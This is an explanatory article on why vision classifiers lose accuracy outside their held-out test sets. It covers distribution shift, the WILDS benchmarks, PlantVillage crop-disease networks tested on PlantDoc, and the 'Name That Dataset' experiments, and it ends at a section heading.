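# Why Vision Models Score Higher on Held-Out Test Sets Than in Real Use, and What Newly Collected Test Sets Show

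## What a held-out test score measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the disease on a leaf or the animal in front of a camera. Most are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to examples instead of writing rules by hand. A classifier's published accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, and those images usually come from the same collection as the training images. When other people photograph the same kinds of things with their own cameras, in their own fields, hospitals or streets, accuracy is often lower, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

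### Training and the random split

A collection is a set of labeled images that one group has gathered under one procedure. During training, the network computes a score for every possible label, and a program compares those scores with the correct label and shifts each adjustable number slightly to reduce the error. The program goes through the training images many times. Accuracy on those same images means little. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a program that stores every training image with its label. Such a program scores 100% on those images but can only guess the label of a new one.

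Engineers therefore divide the collection before training starts. In a random split, they randomly assign each image to the training set or the held-out test set, in a ratio such as 80 to 20. Many teams also set aside a third part, the validation set, and use it to compare settings during development, so that the test set stays untouched until the end.

The test error is the share of the *n* held-out images that the classifier *f* gets wrong. With *x* for an image and *y* for its label:

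test error = (number of test images with *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / *n*

population error = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for a fresh pair (*x*, *y*) from the same distribution

A distribution here is the rule, never stated explicitly, for how often each kind of labelled image appears. Nobody can observe the population error, since that would take infinitely many labelled images, but the test error estimates it as a poll estimates the result of a vote.

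Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together make this a sound estimate. The test images must be independent of the classifier, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A random split is an easy way to ensure that the training and test images share a distribution. Because only chance decides where an image goes, the two parts match, up to luck, even in respects that nobody recorded, such as the cameras, weeks of the year and annotators. For the same reason, the score does not show how well the classifier would do with other cameras or in other weeks. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat any broader conclusion as a separate inference with its own assumptions. Suppose a leaf classifier has 97% held-out accuracy. To conclude that it will work on a particular farm, one has to assume that the farm's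 photographs come from the collection's distribution, and shuffling the collection cannot provide evidence for that. The assumption is a large one, because convenience often determines what a collection contains. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes how collectors turn to whatever source is easiest, such as search engines or existing datasets made for other purposes.

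A random split can also test a model on a task that no user will face. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world differences between training and test conditions, includes microscope slides of lymph node tissue cut into hundreds of thousands of small patches. It omits a test set of random patches from the training slides, on the grounds that no laboratory would have labels for only some patches of a slide. When images come in such clusters, a group split is more realistic, because it puts all the images from a given slide, camera or patient in either the training set or the test set.

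### Sampling error

A test score varies a little by chance. If the true accuracy is *p*, the score on *n* independent images has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. For 10,000 images, the maximum is half a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations either way, so it is at most about plus or minus one point. The interval is narrower for good classifiers, at about plus or minus 0.4 points when accuracy is 95%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a new test set of this size and calculated that even a 99.99% confidence interval is at most plus or minus two points. Chance therefore does not explain a ten-point gap between two such test sets.

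Halving the interval takes four times as many images, which matters for people who photograph and label their own test set. With 100 photographs, the interval can be as wide as ten points each way, so only a large fall in the score will be detectable. The formula is valid only if the images are independent. Twenty frames from one burst of a motion-triggered camera carry little more information than one frame, so an interval that counts them as twenty independent images is too narrow.

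### Why two test scores differ

Recht and colleagues split the difference between two test scores into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution behind it, let S′ be the new test set and D′ its distribution, and let L stand for the error rate on each. With the signs arranged so that a fall in accuracy comes out positive:

L(S′) − L(S) = (L(D) − L(S)) + (L(D′) − L(D)) + (L(S′) − L(D′))

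The left side is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the new one. On the right, L(D) − L(S) is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the original test score overstates the classifier's accuracy because its builders had already used that test set to make choices. The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), is the systematic effect of drawing images from D′ instead of D. The last term is the sampling error of the new test set.

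A team can easily adapt its models to a test set without meaning to. Suppose it scores one model, uses the result to design a second, and scores that on the same test set. The second model now depends partly on the test set. Picking the model with the best test score adds to the problem, even if nobody designs anything with the test set in mind. If each of 20 models independently has a 5% chance of a misleading score, the probability that at least one score is misleading is 64%. Statisticians call the resulting inflation of scores adaptive overfitting. In theory it can be severe in the worst case, but it has been milder in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which reviews the evidence, notes that gains on old test sets have largely carried over to new ones.

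With only two scores for a single classifier, we know the size of the sampling error but can't separate the effect of adaptivity from that of a change of distribution. To separate them, Recht and colleagues scored many models from about a decade of research on rebuilt versions of two famous test sets. If repeated use had inflated the old scores, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. They did not, so the distribution gap was probably the main cause.

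Differences in labelling can also contribute to the distribution gap in the formula, since a distribution covers both images and labels. They are easy to overlook because the images may look alike. *WILDS* describes an example from wildlife cameras, in which some ecologists label every frame of a burst with the animal that triggered the camera, even frames taken after it has left, while others label each frame separately. A classifier that followed either convention perfectly would lose accuracy under the other. Recht and colleagues suspect that small variations in human annotation are behind their own gap. They had reason to, since average accuracy differed by 14 points across three correctly labelled test sets they drew from one pool of photographs, depending on how readily annotators had picked the images.

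### When only the mix of conditions changes

A score can fall a long way without any new kind of image appearing. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate in bright light and 60% accurate in dim light. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each condition is. If 10% of the images are dim, it scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%. If half are dim, it scores 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79%, a drop of 15.2 points with no change to the classifier.

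An evaluator who had recorded the light in each test image could have predicted the 79% from the original test set and the share of dim images at the new place. The prediction would be rough, because if 10% of 10,000 test images are dim, the 60% score on dim images comes from 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. This method would also fail for conditions absent from the collection, such as fog.

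One of the *WILDS* datasets contains microscope images of human cells, and the task is to tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The same network scored 29.9% on one set of new experimental batches and 19.4% on another. *WILDS* attributes the lower score to that set's mix of cell types, which included proportionally fewer cells of the type most common in the training images and more of a rare type on which the network does badly.

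### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the images or labels in a model's training data and those in the data it is later used on. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three kinds.

In covariate shift, the images change but the rule linking image to label stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. Another example is a change from bright to dim light.

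In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. For example, a disease may be rare in one region and common in another. Researchers often build datasets with equal numbers of images per class, and almost no real setting has those proportions. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by how common each class is, so it changes when the proportions change, as in the light example.

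Concept shift is a change in what a label means. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same drink depends on where the labeller lives. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites findings that concept shift accounts for most of the performance loss across a wide range of real datasets. It probably accounts for a smaller share with photographs, because a photograph usually determines its label more completely than a row of census figures does, but the wildlife labels above show that it occurs there too.

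Real shifts mix these kinds. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up the damage. They train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones, and they give most weight to the examples it cannot place with confidence. Those serve as common ground between the two distributions. The rise in error then splits into three terms that add up exactly:

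- error on the common ground minus error on the old examples, both under the old link between inputs and labels, which is large when the new place has more of the examples that were already hard;
- on the common ground alone, error under the new link minus error under the old one;
- error on the new examples minus error on the common ground, both under the new link, which is large when the model fails on examples that were rare or absent in training.

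An increase in dim images would count toward the first term, and fog would count toward the third. The remedies also differ. Giving more weight to the dim images already in the training set may be enough to handle the increase, but fog requires new photographs, and a changed link between images and labels may require new labels. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary.

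How much a given shift lowers accuracy depends on which features the classifier uses. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label within one collection but has no lasting connection with what the label means. The same textbook chapter describes, without naming a source, a roadside detector trained on images from a game engine that drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector learned the texture, did well on further rendered images and failed in a real car. Capture bias is a link between labels and the way people took the pictures, and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) traces it to the collector's equipment and to preferences for certain viewpoints and lighting. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) observes that in web searches for "mug", nearly every handle points to the right. A random split leaves such regularities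 in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that uses them gets a higher held-out score.

### Harder images and the matched reference model

A lower score on new images may be due to the shift, or the new images may be harder, so that even a model trained at the new place would do poorly on them. *WILDS* gives an example from wheat detection, where the task is to draw a box around every wheat head in an overhead photograph of a field. Accuracy is the number of correctly found heads divided by the total of correctly found, missed and falsely reported ones. A network trained on European fields scored 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia. But growers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart whatever the training data.

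A matched reference model separates the two explanations. Evaluators train a second model on data like the new test set and score both models on the same new images, so the difficulty of the images cancels out of the comparison. Ideally, they would train the reference model only on data from the new place, but that takes as many labelled images from there as the original training set held, and none of the *WILDS* datasets had that many. *WILDS* instead used a mixed training set, in which half the photographs from each new field session replaced an equal number of European training images, and tested on the other half.

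On that half, the European model scored 49.6% and the matched model 63.3%. So of the 27.5 points between 77.1% and 49.6%, matched training data recovered 13.7, or about half. The rest reflects harder images, along with whatever the mixed model failed to learn. Individual sessions differ widely:

| Field session | Trained on Europe only | Matched reference model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
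| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |
| Average of all 21 sessions | 49.6% | 63.3% | 13.7 |

The Saskatoon photographs were not especially hard, and the model trained in Europe did almost as well on them as the one trained locally. The Kansas photographs were not especially hard either, but the European model lost 24 points on them, which indicates shift. In Arizona, both shift and difficult photographs lowered the score. Local training more than doubled it, but only to 35%, and *WILDS* cites strong contrast in the photographs and wheat heads hidden under leaves. Each row is based on 100 test images or fewer, so the exact figures are imprecise. The scores also differ so much between fields that a confidence interval computed from the number of photographs is a poor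 guide to the score on the next field.

Comparing held-out and new scores directly can also understate the effect of a shift. For the cell images, accuracy was 35.9% on the held-out set and 29.9% on new batches, a gap of 6 points. But the matched model reached 39.8% on the new batches, so the shift lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The gap was smaller because the held-out images included slightly more of the difficult cell type.

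This method can understate or overstate the accuracy lost to the shift. A model that must fit two regions at once may do worse in the new one than a purely local model would, which makes the loss look smaller. The wheat comparison may make the loss look larger, because the reference model trained on photographs from the same sessions it was tested on, with the same sensor in the same field. A model trained elsewhere in the same country would lack that advantage. Small amounts of local data can still be informative. For the tissue slides, *WILDS* moved one of the ten slides from the new hospital into training, and average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, though results varied a good deal between training runs.

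## Crop disease: from laboratory leaves to field photographs

An app that could name a leaf disease from a phone photograph would help farmers who have no plant pathologist to ask. Many attempts to build one have relied on PlantVillage, a free collection of about 54,000 leaf photographs. In *Plant Diseases Recognition on Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abade, Ferreira and Vidal (2020) reviewed 121 studies from 2010 to 2019 and found that 45 used PlantVillage. Networks trained on PlantVillage usually score above 98% on its held-out images, but they often label fewer than a third of photographs from other sources correctly.

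### The PlantVillage photographs

*An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes how the leaves were photographed. Two technicians took most of the pictures at research stations of American universities, in field trials where the plants had one known disease. They picked leaves, laid each one on grey or black paper outdoors, and photographed it four to seven times with a Sony compact camera in automatic mode, turning the leaf between shots. Maize and squash leaves did not fit in one frame, so the technicians photographed them in sections. The team then cropped away much of the paper and rotated the images so that every leaf tip pointed up. Plant pathologists diagnosed the plants in the field and had often infected them themselves, so the labels should be reliable. Later papers often call these laboratory images, although they were taken in daylight.

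Each label is a pair of crop and condition, such as "potato, late blight" or "potato, healthy". There are 38 pairs for 14 crops, and the number of images per pair varies widely. All 5,507 orange leaves have citrus greening and all 5,090 soybean leaves are healthy. Squash, blueberry and raspberry also have only one label each. These five crops supply 26% of the images, and a program can label those images correctly by recognising the crop alone. A program that answered "orange, citrus greening" every time would score 10.1%.

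The procedure probably also made the labels correlate with the conditions in which the pictures were taken. Since each trial had one disease, an hour of photography would have produced many pictures with the same label, in similar light and on similar paper. The technicians worked in both sun and cloud because farmers would too. But this removes the correlation between light and label only if every disease is photographed in the same mix of weather, and Hughes and Salathé don't describe any attempt to ensure that.

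### From 99.35% to 31.4%

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on PlantVillage in 60 configurations. They used two designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and started each either from random values or, in transfer learning, from values already fitted to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also compared colour images, grey images and images without background, and varied the share of the collection used for training from 20% to 80%. For 41,112 images, about three quarters of the collection, they knew which ones showed the same leaf and used a group split, keeping all images of a leaf in either the training or the test set.

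The best network, a GoogLeNet with transfer learning trained on 80% of the colour images, correctly labelled 99.35% of the held-out images. Trained on only 20% of the images, the same design still reached 98.21%, and Mohanty and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that their networks were not overfitting. This is good evidence that the networks had not simply memorised individual pictures. But in every split, the test leaves came from the same photography sessions as the training leaves, so none of the tests could show whether the networks depended on the conditions of a session.

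To test on other people's photographs, the team ran a Bing image search for each of the 38 labels on April 4, 2016 and downloaded the top ten results. One of the three authors checked the images by eye. Pictures of diseased leaves had to come from reputable sources, mainly agricultural advice services and university plant pathology sites, and show most of the upper side of at least one leaf. If no image for a label passed, the team found at least one by manual search. This produced 121 images.

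Mohanty and colleagues trained a GoogLeNet with transfer learning on 80% of the background-free images. It labelled 38 of the 121 correctly, or 31.4%, compared with 99.24% on its own held-out leaves, a gap of 67.8 points. The abstract of the April 2016 preprint includes the 31.4%. The published abstract keeps the 99.35% but omits the 31.4%, which still appears in the text.

With 38 correct out of 121, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 40%, using the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples. So 121 images are enough to show that accuracy on web pictures of this kind is far below 99%, but too few to distinguish a network with 31% accuracy from one with 37%. With about three images per label, they are also too few to estimate accuracy usefully for any single disease. The images are not a sample of what farmers photograph. Advice services tend to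 publish clear, typical examples, and the checking step kept pictures in which the leaf lay much as it does in PlantVillage, so phone pictures from a field could well be harder to classify.

The published version adds a second set of 119 images, with an accuracy of 31.69%. (No whole number of correct answers gives exactly that figure; the nearest is 38, or 31.9%.) It describes the network behind each result as the best one for that set, and the second was trained on colour images. If the team picked the networks by their scores on the web images, both figures are somewhat too high.

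A change in how common each label is explains very little of the fall. The best network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.993 over the labels in PlantVillage, so it did well on rare labels too, and reweighting nearly perfect scores could not give 31%. Confusion between crops explains more. When the team supplied the crop, as any farmer could, correct answers rose from 38 to 58, an accuracy of 47.9%. That is still poor, since guessing among a known crop's labels gets about 22% on the crops with at least two labels.

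### Eight background pixels

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested whether the conditions of photography alone give away the label. The procedure was simple:

1. From each image of 256 by 256 pixels, keep eight pixels, four at the corners and four at the midpoints of the sides, and discard the rest.
2. Divide the images at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
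3. Fit a random forest to the eight pixels. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts images by a series of thresholds on the pixel values, and the forest combines the answers of its trees.
4. Score the forest on the test images.

It scored 49.0%. Noyan compares this with 2.6%, the score from guessing among 38 equally common labels. The labels are far from equally common, so a fairer baseline is the 10.1% scored by always answering "orange, citrus greening". The 49.0% is far above that too.

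As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The forest scored 11.7%. Random guessing would score 10%, and always answering "1" would score about 11%. So the method does not produce high accuracy when the pixels it uses contain little information about the class. MNIST is an easy control, though, because its margins are almost always blank, and the result does not show how well the edge pixels of ordinary photographs usually predict the class.

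Differences between sessions probably don't account for all of the 49.0%. Noyan describes the eight pixels as containing no information about disease, but some of them probably fell on leaf tissue, since maize and squash leaves overflowed the frame. A camera in automatic mode also adjusts its exposure to the whole scene, so a pale leaf can change how bright the paper around it looks. Noyan split the collection by image rather than by leaf. Each leaf was photographed four to seven times, so many test images showed the same leaf on the same sheet as a training image taken minutes before or after. Splitting by leaf would probably have given a lower score. However, Noyan points out that the forest used default settings and less than 0.1% of the background, so a better program with more pixels could score higher.

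The result shows that a strong shortcut was available, but not how far GoogLeNet relied on it. A network given the whole leaf may use the symptoms, the conditions or both, and would get a high held-out score in each case.

### Why removing the background did not remove the bias

Mohanty and colleagues had worried that their networks might depend on the background paper. They wrote a script that blacked out everything except the leaf and corrected colour casts, which were very strong in some parts of the collection. Their best network then scored 99.24% instead of 99.35%, which could suggest that the networks had been using the leaf all along. The network that scored only 31.4% on web images was one of those trained without backgrounds, so dependence on the background paper cannot be the main reason it failed.

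Noyan explains that capture bias affects the whole picture. The leaf and the background paper share the same lighting and the same camera focus, exposure and colour balance. If the technicians photographed one disease under cloud and another in full sun, the leaf pixels still differ in brightness and contrast after the paper is removed from the image.

To test this, Noyan measured how blurred each image was and trained a random forest on that one number. The forest scored 11.7% with whole images, 10.8% with backgrounds alone and 10.0% with leaves alone. Noyan concludes that removing the background leaves a similar amount of bias, since all three scores are well above the chance level of 2.6%. This evidence is much weaker than the eight-pixel result, because always predicting the most common label would score about the same. Blur probably does carry some information, since a forest with a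 useless input would tend to predict labels in proportion to their frequency and score only about 5%. But the argument from how light and cameras work is more convincing than these scores.

Noyan also disputes the remedy Mohanty and colleagues proposed. They wrote that "more (and more variable) data alone will be sufficient" for a substantial improvement, but they had not tested this by adding such data. Noyan replies that more images may not help if the collection is biased.

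Adding photographs makes a model rely less on a shortcut when the new ones weaken the link between the shortcut and the disease. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs each of early and late blight, with 90% of the early blight photographs taken under cloud and 90% of the late blight photographs taken in sun. A program that uses only the light gets 90% right, both on the training images and on any random held-out part of the collection. On a farm where both diseases occur in all weathers, it gets 50%. Adding 2,000 photographs with the same imbalance leaves the 90% unchanged. If the new photographs instead show each disease half in sun and half under cloud, the program gets 2,800 of the 4,000 right, or 70%. Because the light is now less useful, training favours the symptoms more. But if all the new photographs show late blight in the field, they introduce another shortcut, because a cluttered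 background now predicts late blight.

Noyan found that most labels in a well-known extension of PlantVillage, which Konstantinos Ferentinos described in 2018, had photographs from only one setting. Of the 58 labels, 18 had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory photographs and 12 had both. A network trained on this dataset can rule out the 28 laboratory-only labels by detecting a field background, without any information about the disease. Variety in the photographs therefore helps when it is spread evenly across the labels, and Noyan accepts that carefully chosen new images can reduce the bias.

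### PlantDoc, a collection from the web

Most later tests of PlantVillage networks use PlantDoc, a dataset that Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) built to get pictures with natural backgrounds and lighting. They collected the images from the web and did not photograph any plants, though papers often describe PlantDoc as field data. They searched Google Images and Ecosia for the names of the 38 PlantVillage labels and downloaded about 20,900 images. Four people sorted these, using the text on the source websites and published descriptions of each disease, and removed laboratory pictures and duplicates. Two people checked every image. After dropping labels with fewer than 50 images, they had 2,598 photographs with 27 labels.

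Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked extensive expertise in plant disease and that some PlantDoc labels may be wrong. They give the example of bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot on tomato, which are hard to tell apart by eye. Wrong labels limit the score any network can reach, because a correct answer is counted as an error when the label is wrong.

They also drew a box around each leaf and cut out 9,216 single leaves, which look more like PlantVillage images. They trained three networks on different combinations of images, always starting from ImageNet values, and measured accuracy on these cut-out leaves:

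| Network | Trained on PlantVillage | Trained on PlantDoc leaves | Trained on PlantVillage, then PlantDoc leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19.7% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 30.8% | 46.7% | 62.1% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 39.9% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

PlantVillage images were a poor substitute for PlantDoc images in training but a useful addition to them. Training the strongest network on PlantVillage before PlantDoc raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 70.5%. That gain is probably too large to come only from learning about paper and daylight, so PlantVillage does teach something useful about leaves. The accuracies in the two right-hand columns may be too high. With three or four cut-out leaves per photograph, many test leaves would have come from the same photographs as training leaves if Singh and colleagues split the leaves at random.

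On whole photographs, VGG16 reached 15.1% accuracy after training on PlantVillage, 13.7% after training on PlantDoc and 29.7% after training on both. Even the network trained only on the kind of photograph it was tested on did badly, probably because about 2,000 photographs, shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels, were not enough to learn from.

### Newer networks on the same test

Networks have improved since 2016, but their accuracy still falls on field photographs. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones, on PlantVillage. It scored 99.77% on held-out images and 28.57% on 252 PlantDoc images, with a 95% interval of 23.3% to 34.4%. ResNet18, a larger network, fell from 99.67% to 26.98%. TinyCNN, their own very small design, fell from 98.88% to 13.10%.

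PlantDoc lacks some PlantVillage labels, so a network can lose points by choosing a label that cannot be right. But when Ho-Lam and Nguyen restricted MobileNetV2 to the 27 labels in PlantDoc, its accuracy rose only to 31.35%. They had also randomly rotated and cropped the training images and changed their brightness and colour to imitate variation in the field, yet the accuracy gap was still 71 points. These changes cannot add other leaves, soil or shadows to a picture of one leaf on paper.

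Ho-Lam and Nguyen then used Grad-CAM to see which parts of the picture had influenced the answers. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that most raised the network's score for its chosen label, and they calculated the share of the heat outside the leaf. This share was above 80% in every example they display. It was also that high for some leaves that the network correctly labelled healthy, so the right answer may have had little to do with the leaf. They conclude that the networks had partly learned to recognise the conditions in which the photographs were taken.

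That conclusion fits Noyan's result, but the heat maps support it only modestly. The examples are few, and Ho-Lam and Nguyen call the measure a qualitative diagnostic because it depends on how one outlines the leaf. The share of heat that falls off the leaf also means little unless we know the leaf's size. If a leaf fills a fifth of the picture, heat spread evenly over the image would put 80% outside the leaf. Other published maps suggest the opposite conclusion. Singh and colleagues show networks responding to the lesions of maize blight and tomato bacterial spot, and Mohanty and colleagues show one responding to rust spots on an apple leaf from the web. Since a few selected images can illustrate either view, a stronger test would measure the off-leaf share on all 252 images and compare it with the share of each picture that is not leaf.

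### Does pooling collections close the gap?

Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, came closer to testing the remedy Mohanty and colleagues had proposed. They combined six public collections into one dataset with 167,427 images, 18 crops and 56 labels. Two of the collections are PlantVillage and PlantDoc, and the other four come from Ghana, Uganda, Tanzania and India. Their ResNet-18 network first classifies the crop, then chooses among that crop's diseases.

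They report macro-F1, which is not the same as accuracy. For each label, precision is the share of the network's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of images with that label that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. A rare disease counts as much as a common one, so a network that does well only on common labels gets a low score. The disease scores were:

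| Training images | Macro-F1 on PlantVillage | Macro-F1 on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.07% | 12.88% |
| PlantDoc | 34.08% | 58.09% |
| All six collections | 98.87% | 39.64% |

Nalwanga and colleagues stress the rise from 12.88% to 39.64% on PlantDoc and conclude that varied training data matters more than network design. Their comparison of designs supports the point about design, since an ordinary network that chose among all labels at once scored only 1.7 points lower than theirs on PlantDoc after pooled training. But the pool contained 80% of PlantDoc, so the rise is not evidence that pooling prepares a network for a new place. Those roughly 2,000 photographs were only about 1.5% of the training images, but they came from the same source as the test images. The gain could be due to them, to the other four collections or to both. Training on the other five collections and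 testing on PlantDoc would show which, but Nalwanga and colleagues do not report that result.

The network trained on PlantDoc alone, which serves as a matched reference model, reached 58.09%. About 41 points of the 86-point gap between 99.07% and 12.88% therefore remain even with the right kind of training data. They reflect harder pictures, wrong labels and a much smaller training set. The other 45 points are a rough estimate of the loss from training on the wrong kind of picture. With more PlantDoc images, the reference model would probably have done better, and this estimate would be larger.

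In the table, the PlantDoc score falls from 58.09% to 39.64% when other collections are added to the training data, but part of that drop may be an effect of the averaging. Nalwanga and colleagues also report how well the pooled network recognises crops. For the Ugandan images, its F1 is above 99.8% on each of the three crops, but the overall macro-F1 is 66.89%, which cannot be the average of those three scores. The average probably included crops absent from the Ugandan images, with a zero for each one that the network named by mistake. On PlantDoc, the pooled network's F1 averages 73.3% over the 13 crops that are present, against a reported 60.51%. The PlantDoc network, which never learned any other crops, scored 75.64%. The two networks may therefore recognise crops about equally well, and the difference in disease recognition is probably smaller than reported.

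The same averaging may exaggerate the fall to 12.88%, because PlantVillage has labels that PlantDoc lacks. In Ho-Lam and Nguyen's test, a ResNet18 trained on PlantVillage had a macro-F1 of 20.94% on PlantDoc. The two teams used different test images and training settings, so the averaging is only one possible reason for the difference. Both results are still far below 58%.

Nalwanga and colleagues also note that training on PlantDoc and testing on PlantVillage scores 34.08%, against 12.88% for the reverse. They suggest that cluttered pictures teach a network features that transfer better. This is plausible, since the PlantDoc network did better with about a twentieth as many training images. But PlantVillage is also a much easier test. On PlantVillage, the PlantDoc network scores 65 points below a network trained on PlantVillage itself. On PlantDoc, the PlantVillage network scores 45 points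 below one trained on PlantDoc, so by this measure the transfer from PlantDoc is worse.

### A maize classifier that kept working

At least one PlantVillage network does well on new pictures. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 on 3,080 PlantVillage images of maize to classify each as healthy or diseased. The network classified 771 of 772 held-out images correctly (99.87%).

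They also examined a public maize collection of 4,188 images, whose description names PlantVillage and PlantDoc as its sources. They gave each image a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little with resizing, and compared it with the fingerprints of all the PlantVillage maize images. They found that 3,852 of the images (92%) were copies of PlantVillage images. The network made no errors on a sample of 800 of these copies. Testing it on the whole collection would therefore have given an accuracy of about 99.7% on data that looked independent. Maize is not the only crop with this problem. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, looked for exact image reuse among public grape-leaf collections and warn that overlap can make evaluations look more independent than they are.

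The remaining 336 maize images, presumably from PlantDoc, all showed diseased leaves. The network labelled 324 of them diseased, a recall of 96.4% (95% interval 93.9% to 97.9%). These included 158 of the 161 leaves with northern leaf blight, 107 of the 114 with common rust and 59 of the 61 with gray leaf spot.

This is much better than the 28.57% that the same type of network scored on PlantDoc in Ho-Lam and Nguyen's test, but the task was much easier. The network did not have to recognise the crop, and mistaking rust for blight did not count as an error. The training may also have helped. Asif and colleagues kept most of the network's ImageNet weights fixed and trained only a small final part, which may have limited how closely the network could fit the conditions in PlantVillage. They did not test this.

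Recall also does not count healthy leaves wrongly labelled diseased, so a program that labelled every picture diseased would have a recall of 100%. Asif and colleagues had no new pictures of healthy leaves, because every healthy leaf in the public collection was a PlantVillage copy, and they say they do not know the false-alarm rate. All the healthy leaves in training lay on plain paper, so the network may take a cluttered background for a sign of disease. Because the test contained only diseased leaves, that mistake would raise its score.

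The missing number, the share of healthy leaves wrongly flagged, matters to a farmer because it affects how many alarms are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 maize leaves are diseased and the network finds 96 of them. If it also flags 5% of the healthy leaves, it raises 45 false alarms, and 68% of all its alarms are correct. If it flags half of the healthy leaves, it raises 450 false alarms, and only 18% of all its alarms are correct.

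## Guessing which dataset a photograph came from

PlantVillage photographs are easy to recognise, because nearly all of them show one leaf on plain paper. Researchers built other collections to represent the visual world in general, including streets, rooms, animals and people. If two such collections were both fair samples of that world, nobody could tell which one a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with an experiment called "Name That Dataset".

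### Twelve datasets in 2011

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, using 1,000 random images from each. The datasets, including ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101, were then popular for recognising objects and scenes. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, scored each dataset by a weighted sum of measurements of the image. With the best set of measurements, it named the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

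Some of this is expected because the datasets were built for different purposes. COIL-100 consists of household objects on a black background, and some datasets show whole scenes while others show single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore cut the cars out of the photographs in five datasets and repeated the experiment with only the cars. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among the cars that were easiest to match to a dataset, those from Caltech-101 were mostly side views, those from ImageNet were often racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

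### Cars and people in other datasets

To find out whether such differences matter, Torralba and Efros trained car and person recognisers on each of six datasets and tested every one on all six. In the classification task, the program decides whether a photograph contains a car, and in the detection task it also draws a box around the car. The program ranks the test images by how likely they are to contain a car, and its score, called average precision, is high when the images with cars come first. A perfect ranking scores 100%. A random ranking scores about 5% in the classification test, where 50 of the 1,050 images contain cars.

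| Task | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other five | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4% | 27.5% | 25.9 |
| Car detection | 72.4% | 44.8% | 27.6 |
| Person classification | 43.7% | 23.4% | 20.3 |
| Person detection | 71.1% | 45.6% | 25.5 |

(The original table gives the relative drop for car detection as 48%, but its own averages give 38%.)

Harder test images cannot explain these differences, because both columns average over the same six test sets. They can, however, distort the result for a single classifier. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other five datasets, two of which were easy. On each of those five, a classifier trained on that dataset did better than the ImageNet one. On MSRC, one of the easy datasets, the classifier trained on MSRC scored 78.4% and the ImageNet one scored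 61.0%.

Some of the loss came from images without cars. A recogniser learns from its training set what cars look like and what other things look like, and each dataset has a different selection of other things. Torralba and Efros ran a detection test in which the cars came from the training dataset but the images without cars came from all six datasets. Average precision fell from 67.6% to 53.8% for the recogniser trained on SUN09 and from 56.3% to 47.1% for the one trained on PASCAL VOC. It did not fall for the one trained on ImageNet, which they attribute to the variety of ImageNet's images without cars.

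They also estimated how useful training images from one dataset are for another dataset's test. On the PASCAL VOC test, one LabelMe car was as useful for training as 0.26 of a PASCAL car, so it took about four LabelMe cars to match one PASCAL car. Images from every dataset they compared were less useful on another dataset's test than on their own.

### Three datasets of web images

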